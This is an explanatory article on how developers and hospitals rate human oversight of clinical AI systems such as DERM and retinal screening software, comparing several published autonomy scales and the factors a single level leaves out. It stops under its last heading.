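# Self-Rated Levels of Human Oversight for Clinical AI, and Whether the Ratings Can Be Trusted

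## What an oversight level says about a clinical AI system

A clinical AI system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, make or carry out decisions about patient care. Developers, and the hospitals and clinics that deploy these systems, often describe them by an oversight level, a step on a scale from full human control to full autonomy. They usually choose the step themselves, and the right choice can be unclear.

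Published descriptions of DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, suggest different levels of oversight. A healthcare worker photographs a suspicious mole through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and the software suggests a diagnosis. In May 2026, *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (Digital Health, 2026) described DERM as software that hospital staff use to flag likely cancers and support triage. A reader of that article would probably call it supervised. In October, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that all 18 hospital trusts in one region of England's National Health Service (NHS) were adopting DERM, and that it could discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist seeing them. A reader of that article would call it autonomous.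 Skin Analytics (2026) announced the regional rollout as "autonomous medical AI", but in the same press release the region's chief medical officer spoke of using AI "alongside clinical expertise".

People who assign different oversight levels to the same system may all be right, because hospitals can use it in different ways. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to adopt, hospitals can run DERM either as an automated tool or with a healthcare professional's review. The algorithm is the same either way. An assessment costs £30 per referral, and a review by the company's own dermatologist costs £17 more. The human review is in effect an optional extra, so you can't tell from the software alone whether a given hospital has bought it.

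### What the software does, and who watches it

Clinical AI systems do different jobs. Some only flag the moles or scans that someone should look at soon. Others measure, for instance by estimating a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Some recommend a diagnosis, and others decide, as DERM does when a benign label takes a patient off the urgent cancer pathway. Some systems also act. For example, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a programme in Utah that lets AI models refill prescriptions.

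The standard terms for the human's position are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) sets out in a diagram. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without human review of the case.

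Poursoltan and colleagues give clinical examples for similar definitions. A clinician who checks a drafted reply to a patient's message before sending it is in the loop. An automated phone service for routine outreach has a human on the loop when staff review selected conversations afterwards, since no clinician sits in on every call. Their fully automated category covers systems that extract data from charts or contact patients on their own, and that escalate certain cases (hand them to staff) under criteria fixed in advance. Patient outreach appears as an example both on the loop and under automation, so the line between the two is thin. It seems to depend on whether staff routinely review what the system did or mostly wait for it to pass them a case.

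Silent deployment is outside the scale. The system runs on current patients' data and the hospital logs its outputs, but nobody treating the patients sees or uses them. A hospital might run a sepsis model this way to compare its predictions with what then happened. No clinician checks the outputs, but patients need no protection from them because they cannot affect care. Poursoltan and colleagues add that these arrangements are not stages every product should pass through, and that for many uses a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently.

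"Human" needs defining as much as "loop" does. The overseer can be the treating clinician, but can also be a remote reviewer who never meets the patient. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes such an arrangement for DERM at two NHS trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics re-read cases within 48 hours. The reviewer had the patient's history and the smartphone pictures, but not the separate digital camera images that hospital dermatologists could consult when available. An auditor who samples finished cases is also an overseer, but may review a case too late to help that patient.

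Under the pathway in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, patients whose lesions DERM labels benign receive their results with advice to keep monitoring the lesion and to seek help if it changes. This is a sensible precaution, but if it counted as oversight, every discharge would count as supervised. Poursoltan and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving "human" for health system staff, which seems right.

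### Declared, designed and received oversight

People use "oversight level" to mean three different things, which are named separately here. The declared level is the level that a developer or deployer states for its own system. Designed oversight is the human checks that the instructions, contract or workflow call for. Received oversight is the checks that the system's outputs actually get in use.

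In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics describes DERM as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer independently and "without oversight", which is about as strong as declarations of autonomy get.

The designed oversight is more cautious. NHS England advises hospitals new to DERM to consider starting with a second read, and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". It wants the second read to continue for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years in which NICE expects further evidence. Skin Analytics calls the staged start sensible on the same page where it makes its "without oversight" claim. Its platform can also send patients with the darkest skin types to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company estimates that these are typically 2 to 4% of patients. But it reminds hospitals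 that NICE's recommendations are guidance, open to local judgement, so the designed oversight may well differ between neighbouring trusts.

The oversight a system actually receives can be measured from records. Thomas and colleagues, some of them from Skin Analytics, published such records for DERM covering July 2021 to October 2022. DERM's device classification did not require a second read, but the pathway included one for every case the software marked for discharge. Reviewers overturned 1,317 of the 3,344 proposed discharges, with rates between 36% and 49% depending on the hospital and the software version.

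The benefit of overturning these decisions is harder to judge. Hospital dermatologists later discharged many of the same patients, from 11% in one group to 40% in another. Reviewers overturned 583 discharges by the older version, and 12 skin cancers were found among those cases. None were found among the 734 overturned discharges by the newer version, though the hospital dermatologists may have found other conditions worth treating. The human check did change what happened to many patients, but its benefit in catching missed cancers was small and, in the later period, not visible.

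The figures differ when a pathway has no second read, but by less than the word "autonomous" suggests. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) covers a study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, where a skin cancer AI discharged benign cases with no clinician review and sent high-risk cases to a dermatologist working remotely. After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, so more than two thirds still needed a person to decide what happened next.

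In Birmingham and West Suffolk, patients got more checking than the device's classification required. The opposite mismatch is more worrying. A hospital may declare a human in the loop while the clinician, rushed or used to the software being right, accepts whatever appears on the screen. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. On its diagram, AMIA warns about this or a similar problem, saying that a human "check" is not enough.

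### Autonomy is not capability or accuracy

An oversight level describes how autonomous a system is, meaning who reviews its outputs and when. It doesn't measure capability (the range of things the system can do) or accuracy (how often it gets them right), so a more autonomous system isn't necessarily a better one.

DERM sorts lesions into seven categories and cannot assess those on the palms or soles, under the nails, or too large for the lens. According to company data reported by NICE, it cannot assess about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway. Despite this narrow capability, DERM can work alone. A language model that drafts replies to patients' messages can write about almost any condition, yet a hospital may reasonably require a clinician to approve every draft.

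Accuracy and autonomy can also change independently. Between the two versions that Thomas and colleagues studied, DERM's specificity for benign lesions (the share of them that it correctly labelled benign) rose from 41–49% to 70–73%, but the second read stayed in place. A hospital that follows NHS England's advice will at some point drop the second read with no change to the algorithm, because its staff have become surer of their photography and of which lesions to exclude. The rule for black and brown skin requires extra review because the evidence is limited, not because the results are worse. NHS England describes DERM's performance in these patients as similar to that in the wider population, but on far fewer cases.

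Oversight can change the combined accuracy of the AI and its reviewer. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a professional's review could raise the figure to around 98%. The review would also lower specificity, so more people with harmless lesions would stay on the urgent pathway. Whether that trade-off is worth a dermatologist's time depends partly on values and staffing, and the people involved disagree. Lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about AI working without professional review. Clinicians in an evaluation at four NHS trusts found the review reassuring, but would accept its eventual removal if the data supported that. The British Association of Dermatologists, quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, wanted every patient to have some input from a dermatologist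 until there was more evidence.

### Where the scales came from

The scales are much older than clinical AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels to describe how human operators and computers share work. Sheridan and Verplank were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studying the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, which required operators and computers to work together.

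The scale is now most familiar in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything without computer assistance. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives. At successively higher levels it narrows the options, suggests one, carries it out if the human approves, carries it out unless the human objects in time, and carries it out and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. The scale already contains the modern distinction between a human in the loop, who must approve an action, and a human on the loop, who has only a chance to object. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

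The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That description would also fit some clinical reviewers who supervise from the upper levels today.

The paper of 2000 also made a change that matters for medicine. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work itself into four stages, any of which can be manual, fully automatic or somewhere between:

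- Information acquisition is the gathering of raw data. With DERM, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes the pictures and judges whether the lesion is suitable, so this stage is largely manual.
- Information analysis turns the data into an assessment. DERM does this entirely by algorithm.
- Decision selection is the choice of what to do. On an autonomous pathway the software makes it for benign lesions and a dermatologist makes it for the rest. With a second read, a dermatologist has the last word on all of them.
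- Action implementation carries the choice out, which may mean sending a results letter or removing a melanoma. Software can manage the letter.

The car industry then made single-number ratings popular again. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the vehicle drives itself under all conditions). Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace J3016 back through the four-stage model to the undersea scale, and cite the driving levels to show that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Several medical scales borrowed the format.

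Liu and colleagues use a five-level scale for AI agents in any industry, which names each level by the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The organisation assessing its own agent selects the level, which feeds into the agent's risk tier. When a developer or hospital rates its own clinical AI system this way, readers may not learn how much oversight each patient's case receives. For example, they can tell from DERM's "autonomous" label that a hospital may use the product without a second read, but not whether a particular patient in Bradford will get one.

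## The main scales, level by level

Some primary-care offices use software to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. An assistant photographs the back of each eye, and the software examines the pictures. Suppose it answers either "refer," which means that the patient should see an eye specialist, or "rescreen in 12 months." The family doctor receives the answer and arranges the referral or the next screening, but no eye doctor reads the images.

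The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* describes a product of this kind, IDx-DR, as an autonomous tool for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. But the same arrangement is rated anywhere from near the bottom to the top on six published scales of AI autonomy, because the scales differ on what counts as a decision, whose involvement matters and who should answer for a mistake.

### From driving to drug doses

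Bitterman, Aerts and Mak adapted the driving levels to medicine in a short article of 2020, *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list its five levels by name. The duties at each level are easiest to follow with a driver in mind:

- Data presentation: the software shows the clinician something, such as an outline around a suspicious area on a scan. The clinician interprets it, decides and acts.
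- Clinical decision support: the software adds an assessment or a suggestion. The clinician still decides and acts.
- Conditional automation: the software decides within set conditions, and a clinician has to be ready to take over, like a driver whose car can ask for help.
- High automation: the software decides within set conditions, and nobody has to stand by.
- Full automation: the software decides with nobody standing by and without those limits.

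In medicine, "deciding" at the upper levels may mean only that the software reaches a diagnosis. Somebody may still have to write the prescription or book the operation, and it isn't clear from the level names who does this. Liability falls on either the clinician or the AI developer, and developers presumably take on more of it as clinicians do less.

*Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement on a Harvard Medical School website, says that such a model is meant to help regulators and evaluators judge risk. The statement concerns how autonomously people intend to deploy a system, so a level of this kind describes oversight as designed.

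Verdicchio and Perin object to treating the clinician and the AI developer as the only parties involved. Their example is software that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. If a patient's malformation goes unnoticed, the scanner or the program that cleans up the images may have been faulty. The reference atlas of an average brain may have hidden the abnormality, or the researchers may have left the relevant measurement out of their geometric model. The classifier may have failed, or it may have been right and the clinician overruled it. Six parties could be at fault, but a scale with two columns can list only two. This seems a strong objection to using levels to assign blame, but a weaker one to using them to describe work, since a hospital still needs to know whether anybody checks the output.

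*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) numbers its levels from 0 to 4 and illustrates them with software that sets drug doses. Members of the research team had developed such software, the AI Clinician, to guide the use of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in patients with sepsis.

Level 0 is standard care without AI, the baseline for judging whether the AI has made dosing safer. At level 1, clinicians can see the AI's recommended dose and are free to ignore it. They make the decision, give the drug and bear the responsibility, and the team should be able to carry on if the software fails. At level 2, the AI changes the doses while doctors check continually and can take over at any moment. The doctors keep the final decision and the responsibility.

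At level 3, a human no longer checks the AI continually. The AI changes the doses and alerts a human when its uncertainty is high. The human may take a while to respond, so the patient has to be safe in the meantime. The software must also detect when its own answer may be wrong, which was not necessary at level 2. A real example is a ventilator that adjusts itself as it weans a patient off breathing support. Level 4 has no human backup. In 2021, Festor and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in healthcare. They assign the final decision and the burden of responsibility to the AI at both levels.

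They also rate some existing types of system. Software that detects a stroke on a brain scan and alerts a doctor is at level 1. A machine that adjusts the flow of an anaesthetic during surgery is at level 2, because an anaesthetist supervises it throughout and can take control.

Festor and colleagues also consider whether a human has given the AI a precise target. With the anaesthetic machine, the anaesthetist has specified how much of the drug should be in the patient's body, and the machine works only to hit that target. They write that autonomy arises when the AI is not working to such a precise human specification. The AI Clinician would count as autonomous, because doctors disagree about what the targets should be in sepsis and the software has learned its own strategy. This distinction is sensible, but it isn't part of the level definitions, so a team that rated a new infusion pump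 from the definitions alone could easily overlook who chose the target.

### The AMA's categories

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American clinicians use to report their services. *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and the classification can affect payment. The panel that edits the codes accepted a revised version of the appendix in May 2026. The revision takes effect in January 2027, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026), so the older definitions still apply in October 2026.

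In the revised version, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data but does not turn them into a score or classification, or draw conclusions. A physician or another qualified professional has to interpret the output and write the report. The AMA's example is an algorithm that assesses an electrocardiogram for risk of cardiac dysfunction.

Augmentative software produces a different kind of measure from its input data. Software that only adds, averages or measures does not qualify. The AMA's example is a non-invasive estimate of fractional flow reserve, which indicates how badly a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. The physician then decides how to use the estimate, perhaps in planning an operation.

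Autonomous software goes further and interprets its own measurements, with no physician involved between input and output. The physician's role afterwards determines the grade:

- Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician uses their judgement to implement or reject it.
- Level II: the software is about to act on its recommendation, and the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for instance after an alert.
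- Level III: the software starts the treatment or other action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. The physician reviews how well this is working, typically over several interventions.

Levels I and II differ in whether the physician must approve an action or object to stop it, a distinction Sheridan and Verplank made in their earlier undersea scale. Even at Level III, a physician oversees the results. The AMA has no level for a system that treats patients without human oversight, so its "autonomous" means less than the word suggests. The appendix covers the work that software and physicians do, but not who is liable at any level.

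The revision could also change a product's category even if the product stays the same. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach, but the revised version lists "likelihood of" among the phrases typical of assistive software. The 2025 edition required a physician to interpret and report all augmentative output, while the new one requires this only in some cases. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* says the text was rewritten because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative. By then, the panel had accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021. If people who work with the categories professionally found the boundaries unclear, a hospital manager probably will too.

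### Six levels for dentistry

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) also starts from the driving levels but focuses more on what the software can do. Shujaat describes the framework as conceptual. Nobody has tested it empirically, and no expert panel has agreed on it.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
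| L0, human-controlled | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| L1, assistive | Clinician, with findings highlighted by the AI | Clinician | Clinician |
| L2, advisory | Clinician, who approves or rejects the AI's recommendation | Clinician or staff | Clinician |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Clinician sets the task and AI shares authority within it | AI, once the clinician has started it | Clinician and system together |
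| L4, high autonomy | AI, with a clinician at checkpoints and for exceptions | AI | Shared at institutional level |
| L5, full autonomy in a defined context | AI | AI | Institution and regulators |

The important boundary is between L2, where the software only informs the dentist, and L3, where it also acts. An example of L3 is a robot that guides the placement of a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved. The dentist watches and can interrupt, and the system must pause at a checkpoint before any irreversible step. Shujaat's main worry at this level is that the dentist will stop paying attention and miss the moment to intervene.

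At L4, the software could monitor a patient's orthodontic treatment, refine the plan and prepare the next set of aligners for manufacture, checking in with the dentist at agreed points. L5 is hypothetical. Shujaat imagines a mobile unit that diagnoses and carries out simple treatment in remote areas, while people supervise from a distance and review its work afterwards.

From L2 upwards, the rating holds only inside a "clinical operating domain". Shujaat takes the idea from the driving standard, in which a car may be able to drive itself on some roads but not others. The dental version specifies the setting, the type of patient, the procedure, the imaging equipment available and the contraindications. It also includes a "reversibility window", the period in which somebody can still undo what the software has done.

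Specifying the domain makes the label more informative. Software validated for finding tooth decay on adults' X-rays might need a lower level, or a narrower domain, for children, who move more during imaging and have a mix of milk and adult teeth. A developer who declares "L4" without specifying the domain leaves out much of the rating.

Shujaat also asks raters to assign a separate level to each function of a product. The highest degree of execution that the software may carry out in its domain determines the function's level.

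### Scales for AI agents

The remaining two scales are for AI agents, which can plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for medical agents, mainly those that work with images.

At level 1, assisted autonomy, the agent answers questions, suggests findings or fills in parts of a report, and a clinician confirms every decision. At level 2, cooperative autonomy, it breaks a task into steps by itself, calls on other programs and presents a combined result, such as a list of possible diagnoses. A clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it, and can override it. The clinician decides at both levels, but at level 2 the agent does more work before the clinician sees any of it.

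A level 3 agent runs the whole workflow. It checks image quality, makes the diagnosis, writes the report, schedules the follow-up, and escalates exceptions to a human. According to Zhu and colleagues, no current system fully achieves this. They don't specify who is responsible at each level, and they list liability among the field's open challenges.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is very large. At level 2, a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action, while at level 3 people see mostly the exceptions. A system with a human on the loop has no obvious place between them.

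Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote for agents in general and named each level after the role of the user. These are the same five roles that Liu and colleagues use in their risk framework. Feng and colleagues explain them with one request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- Operator (level 1): the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a document, and does nothing that the user hasn't asked for or approved.
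- Collaborator (level 2): user and agent divide the work between them. The user can edit anything the agent produces and take over its tasks at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks for the user's opinion as it goes. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an action with serious consequences.
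- Observer (level 5): the agent does everything. The user can read a log of its activity and can switch it off.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the level is a design decision. Throughout their example, the agent's model, tools and environment stay the same, and only the way the user is involved changes. The developer chooses the level, though they suggest that outside bodies could certify it. Their scale also has no separate column for responsibility, but they consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes work where a lack of human involvement could cause legal trouble.

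Levels on this scale indicate human oversight only if the user is human, and Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. In their example, a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, and the chatbot is then the medical agent's user. This definition would matter a lot in a hospital, because an agent in such a chain could earn a low autonomy level by consulting its user at every step, without any human having looked at anything.

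### The retinal camera on all six scales

The AMA lists retinal imaging as an autonomous service, and the revised table puts it at Level I. The other ratings below come from applying the published definitions to the example, with the dental framework applied by analogy. A careful reader might rate some of them one level higher or lower.

| Scale | Level of the retinal camera | Why |
|---|---|---|
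| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | High automation, the fourth of five levels | The software makes the diagnosis with no specialist standing by, but only for one disease |
| Festor and colleagues | Level 3, on a scale from 0 to 4 | The software settles whether the patient needs a specialist, and nobody supervises it continuously |
| AMA | Autonomous, Level I of three | No physician interprets the images, but one has to implement or reject the recommendation |
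| Shujaat | L2, on a scale from L0 to L5 | The software recommends a referral and doesn't carry it out |
| Zhu and colleagues | Level 1 of three, if it is an agent at all | A doctor confirms what happens next, and the software performs only part of the workflow |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 of five, observer | Nobody can influence the software between the photograph and the answer |

Much of the disagreement is about the family doctor. Shujaat's L2 fits because a clinician has to arrange the referral, and the AMA's Level I fits for a similar reason. But Shujaat expects the clinician at L2 to review the recommendation actively and control the final interpretation. Most family doctors have authority over the referral but almost none over the diagnosis, because they can't grade retinal photographs nearly as well as a specialist. They can reject "rescreen in 12 months" if, say, the patient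 has complained of blurred vision, but they can't challenge the software's reading of the image.

The Festor rating is also open to dispute for this reason. If the family doctor treats the answer as advice, the camera is at level 1, like the software that alerts doctors to strokes. If the office routinely follows the answer, the software is in effect making the decision, and level 3 is more accurate. But level 3 also requires the software to recognise images it can't judge and pass them to a person. A system that always answered "refer" or "rescreen", however poor the photograph, would be closer to level 4.

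Zhu and colleagues' scale may not apply to the camera. They define a medical agent by six abilities, including planning, memory and tool use, and contrast agents with models that turn an input into an output in a single pass. A program that sorts photographs into two groups sounds like one of those models. The scale is meant to measure how much of a clinical workflow a machine can run, and the camera runs little of it, so the camera may be too simple for the scale even though it can diagnose patients without a specialist.

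Two changes to the office show what affects the rating on each scale. Suppose first that the practice connects the software to its appointment system, so that referrals go out automatically, but the software reads the images as before. The service would move to Level II on the AMA's scale if the doctor had a chance to stop each referral, or to Level III if referrals went ahead and the doctor reviewed the results later. It would move from L2 to about L4 on Shujaat's scale, because the software now executes an action. The Bitterman, Festor and Feng ratings would not change.

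Now suppose that the referrals are manual again, but the practice pays an eye doctor to read every image before the patient hears anything. The camera would drop to decision support on the Bitterman scale and to level 1 on Festor's, and the service would no longer fit the AMA's autonomous category. Shujaat's rating would remain L2, though it would suit this arrangement much better. The level on Feng's scale is hard to determine because the eye doctor didn't request the reading and so isn't the software's user. The most important safeguard in the process might therefore not affect the level.

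### What the levels measure

A level number means very little without the name of its scale. "Level 3" could describe software that a clinician must be ready to take over from (Bitterman) or software that needs no continuous supervision (Festor). On the AMA's scale, it describes a treatment that continues unless a physician steps in. On Shujaat's scale, it could describe a robot working in a patient's mouth while the dentist watches, and on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that repeatedly prompts its user for an opinion. Nobody has fully built a Level 3 system as defined on Zhu and colleagues' scale.

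Three of the scales depend mainly on the machine's work, but on different aspects of it. The AMA's scale considers what kind of output the software produces, Shujaat's considers what the software may carry out, and Zhu and colleagues' considers how much of the workflow it covers. Systems that are similar on one scale can therefore differ on another. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* cites ChestLink, which has European approval to report normal chest X-rays automatically. ChestLink and the retinal camera do similar work by the AMA's standard because both interpret images without a specialist. But ChestLink also issues the report, which is a step beyond advice by Shujaat's standard.

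Feng and colleagues look at the human's role instead, as do Festor and colleagues for the most part. This is closer to what people usually mean by oversight, but its weakness is that somebody has to decide which human counts. In the retinal example, it could be the assistant who takes the photograph, the family doctor or the absent eye doctor, and each choice gives a different answer. The patient has more at stake than any of them but isn't a user or an overseer on any of the six scales.

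The scales are least settled on risk. The Harvard statement presents autonomy levels as a model of risk. Festor and colleagues agree that autonomy and risk are correlated, but point out that an AI that mows a lawn badly does far less harm than one that drifts out of its lane on a motorway. Shujaat lists risk as rising with each level, from minimal to very high, but explains that risk is partly independent of the level. Planning a series of removable aligners is less dangerous than drilling into bone, even if the software has the same autonomy in both.

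*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a grid that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum uses to categorize medical software. One axis is how serious the patient's condition is, and the other is whether the software informs clinical management, drives it, or diagnoses and treats. Across those three uses, the category rises from I to III for a serious condition and from II to IV for a critical one. If diabetic retinopathy counts as serious, the retinal camera belongs in category III because it diagnoses, and a version that only gave an eye doctor extra information would belong in category I. The grid seems a better guide to risk than any of the autonomy scales because it includes the severity of the patient's condition.

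The sharpest disagreement is over legal responsibility. The software might answer "rescreen in 12 months" for a patient who already has severe retinopathy, and the patient might lose some sight before the year is out. Festor's level 3 places the burden of responsibility on the AI. Verdicchio and Perin would reject this, arguing that software has neither the autonomy nor the awareness to be a moral agent, and that blaming it would send no useful message to anyone. On the Bitterman scale, high automation points to the developer. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, goes further and defines autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. The article appears on the website of Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, so at least one developer has been willing to publicise the principle.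 At Shujaat's L2, however, the clinician is accountable, in this case a family doctor who could not have seen the disease in the photograph.

Developers and hospitals can't move legal liability to somebody else by choosing a level. Contracts, regulators and courts will decide who is liable. Verdicchio and Perin propose that these decisions follow a "principle of confidence", already familiar from surgical teams and road traffic, under which people who work together may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly unless there are clear signs that they aren't. A family doctor could then rely on the software in an ordinary case, but not for a type of patient outside its authorised use or when there are serious doubts about its answer. Verdicchio and Perin recognise a difficulty with this. A doctor has to examine an answer to notice that it is wrong, but the retinal camera is in the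 office because nobody there can read the images.

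## What a single level leaves out

A hospital can truthfully report a "human in the loop" whether the human is an eye specialist who grades retinal photographs all day or a family doctor who can't read them. Even if every hospital used the same scale, two systems at the same level could expose patients to very different dangers. The level can stay the same when any of nine factors changes: the stage of the work, the patient, the severity and permanence of the harm, the time available to intervene, what the reviewer can see, the reviewer's skill and workload, who wrote the escalation rule, the number of cases, and the software version.

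### Stages of the work and groups of patients

A thyroid ultrasound has two steps, moving the probe over the neck and then interpreting the images. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does the scanning itself while safety staff supervise and clinicians interpret the findings. It also describes abdominal ultrasound for rural patients, in which a distant specialist controls a robot over a 5G connection. A hospital that rated only the diagnosis would put both systems at the same level, because a clinician interprets the images in both cases.

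But no clinician chose where the thyroid robot put the probe. If the robot misses the edge of the gland, a nodule there won't appear in any image, and even a careful reader can't find it. In tests on people, the robot's scans were close in quality to those clinicians took by hand, so such misses may be rare. The level would have been the same if the scans had been poor. Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model would separate the two systems because it rates information gathering separately.

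Autonomy can also differ from one patient to the next. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe software that uses prostate MRI scans and other clinical information to sort patients into three groups. They devised the arrangement as a case study in European law and did not test it on patients. If the software is confident that a man has no clinically significant cancer, its answer is the final diagnosis. A radiologist reads the scan if the software finds no cancer but is less confident, or if it rates the scan as likely to show cancer.

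The human is out of the loop for men in the first group and in the loop for everyone else. Shojaei and colleagues call the system "semiautonomous", which fairly describes the department's work but not any individual patient's care. The patients who don't get a radiologist are the ones for whom a missed cancer would go unnoticed.

ProAI also estimates the risk of significant cancer from a prostate MRI, but it is a decision aid. According to *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, it supports routine reporting, and radiology workload fell 32% during its prospective use in 1,978 consecutive examinations. A department could loosely describe either system as AI that leaves the difficult decisions to radiologists, although only the first system clears patients by itself.

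The share of patients whose scans are read without a radiologist can vary widely between hospitals. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, simulated a similar pathway on 1,612 past scans from two Dutch hospitals and one in Norway. Fifteen versions of one model scored each scan. The pathway used the AI's reading, whether positive or negative, when the scores agreed closely, and the radiologist's reading when they didn't.

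The researchers wanted the combined pathway to catch more cancers than radiologists alone, while allowing specificity to fall by up to ten percentage points. A fall in specificity means more biopsies for men without significant cancer. By this standard, the AI could read 20% of scans alone at University Medical Center Groningen and 10% at the second Dutch hospital. In Trondheim, the improvement at 10% was not statistically significant. When the researchers allowed specificity to fall by only five points, none of the three hospitals had a statistically significant result.

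The hospitals also differed in which patients' scans the AI read alone. In these scenarios, radiologists had marked at least a questionable lesion on 77% of those scans in Groningen, but on only 15% in Trondheim. Saying that the AI handles the healthy patients would therefore be roughly right for Trondheim but badly wrong for Groningen.

### How bad, how permanent and how fast

Wu and colleagues rate the thyroid robot as "task-based autonomy", which means a human sets the goal and supervises while the machine performs a limited task. They give the same rating to a robot that has stitched the bowels of pigs and to one that repairs a bulging aorta by placing a graft inside it through the blood vessels. After a poor thyroid scan, the patient usually just needs a second scan, whereas a misplaced aortic graft can block the blood supply to an organ. The automatic aortic repair succeeded in its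 first four patients without a major complication, but that is too few patients to show how often it fails.

Severity and reversibility need separate attention. A hospital might catch a dangerous prescription before the pharmacist dispenses it, while a small surgical scar is permanent. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, distinguishes between drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously, and recommends human oversight before irreversible actions. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it. A scale that rewards approval makes this easy to forget. The wrong injection is just as hard to remove from a patient's body whether a doctor approved it or software gave it alone.

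The danger of an action also depends on the patient. Suppose two heart failure clinics let software schedule follow-up visits without asking anyone. One treats stable patients, and the other treats people who have just left hospital with low blood pressure and failing kidneys. Both clinics have the same oversight level, but a visit booked three weeks too late could be much more serious at the second. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* uses scheduling to illustrate this point, and recommends that the risk rating change with the patient's condition and with any missing information.

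A single level also leaves out how much time a clinician has to intervene. Suppose two systems both act unless a clinician objects. One books a scan for next week, and a nurse can cancel it until then. The other increases an infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the patient responds within minutes. Both have a human on the loop, but the person overseeing the second may not reach the bedside before the harm occurs. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts drug dosing and ventilator settings in its highest risk tier because mistakes there can be irreversible and leave little time to respond. It bases the tier on clinical consequences, not on how sophisticated the software is.

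More autonomy can be safer when time is short, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues about AI agents in finance. People who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, so a system that can put itself into a tested safe state may be less risky than one that needs a person to step in. In a hospital, if a sensor fails, an infusion pump that returns to a dose doctors have already approved might be safer than one that sounds an alarm and waits. Most autonomy scales would rate the first pump as more autonomous, so many readers would assume it was more dangerous.

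### The person doing the checking

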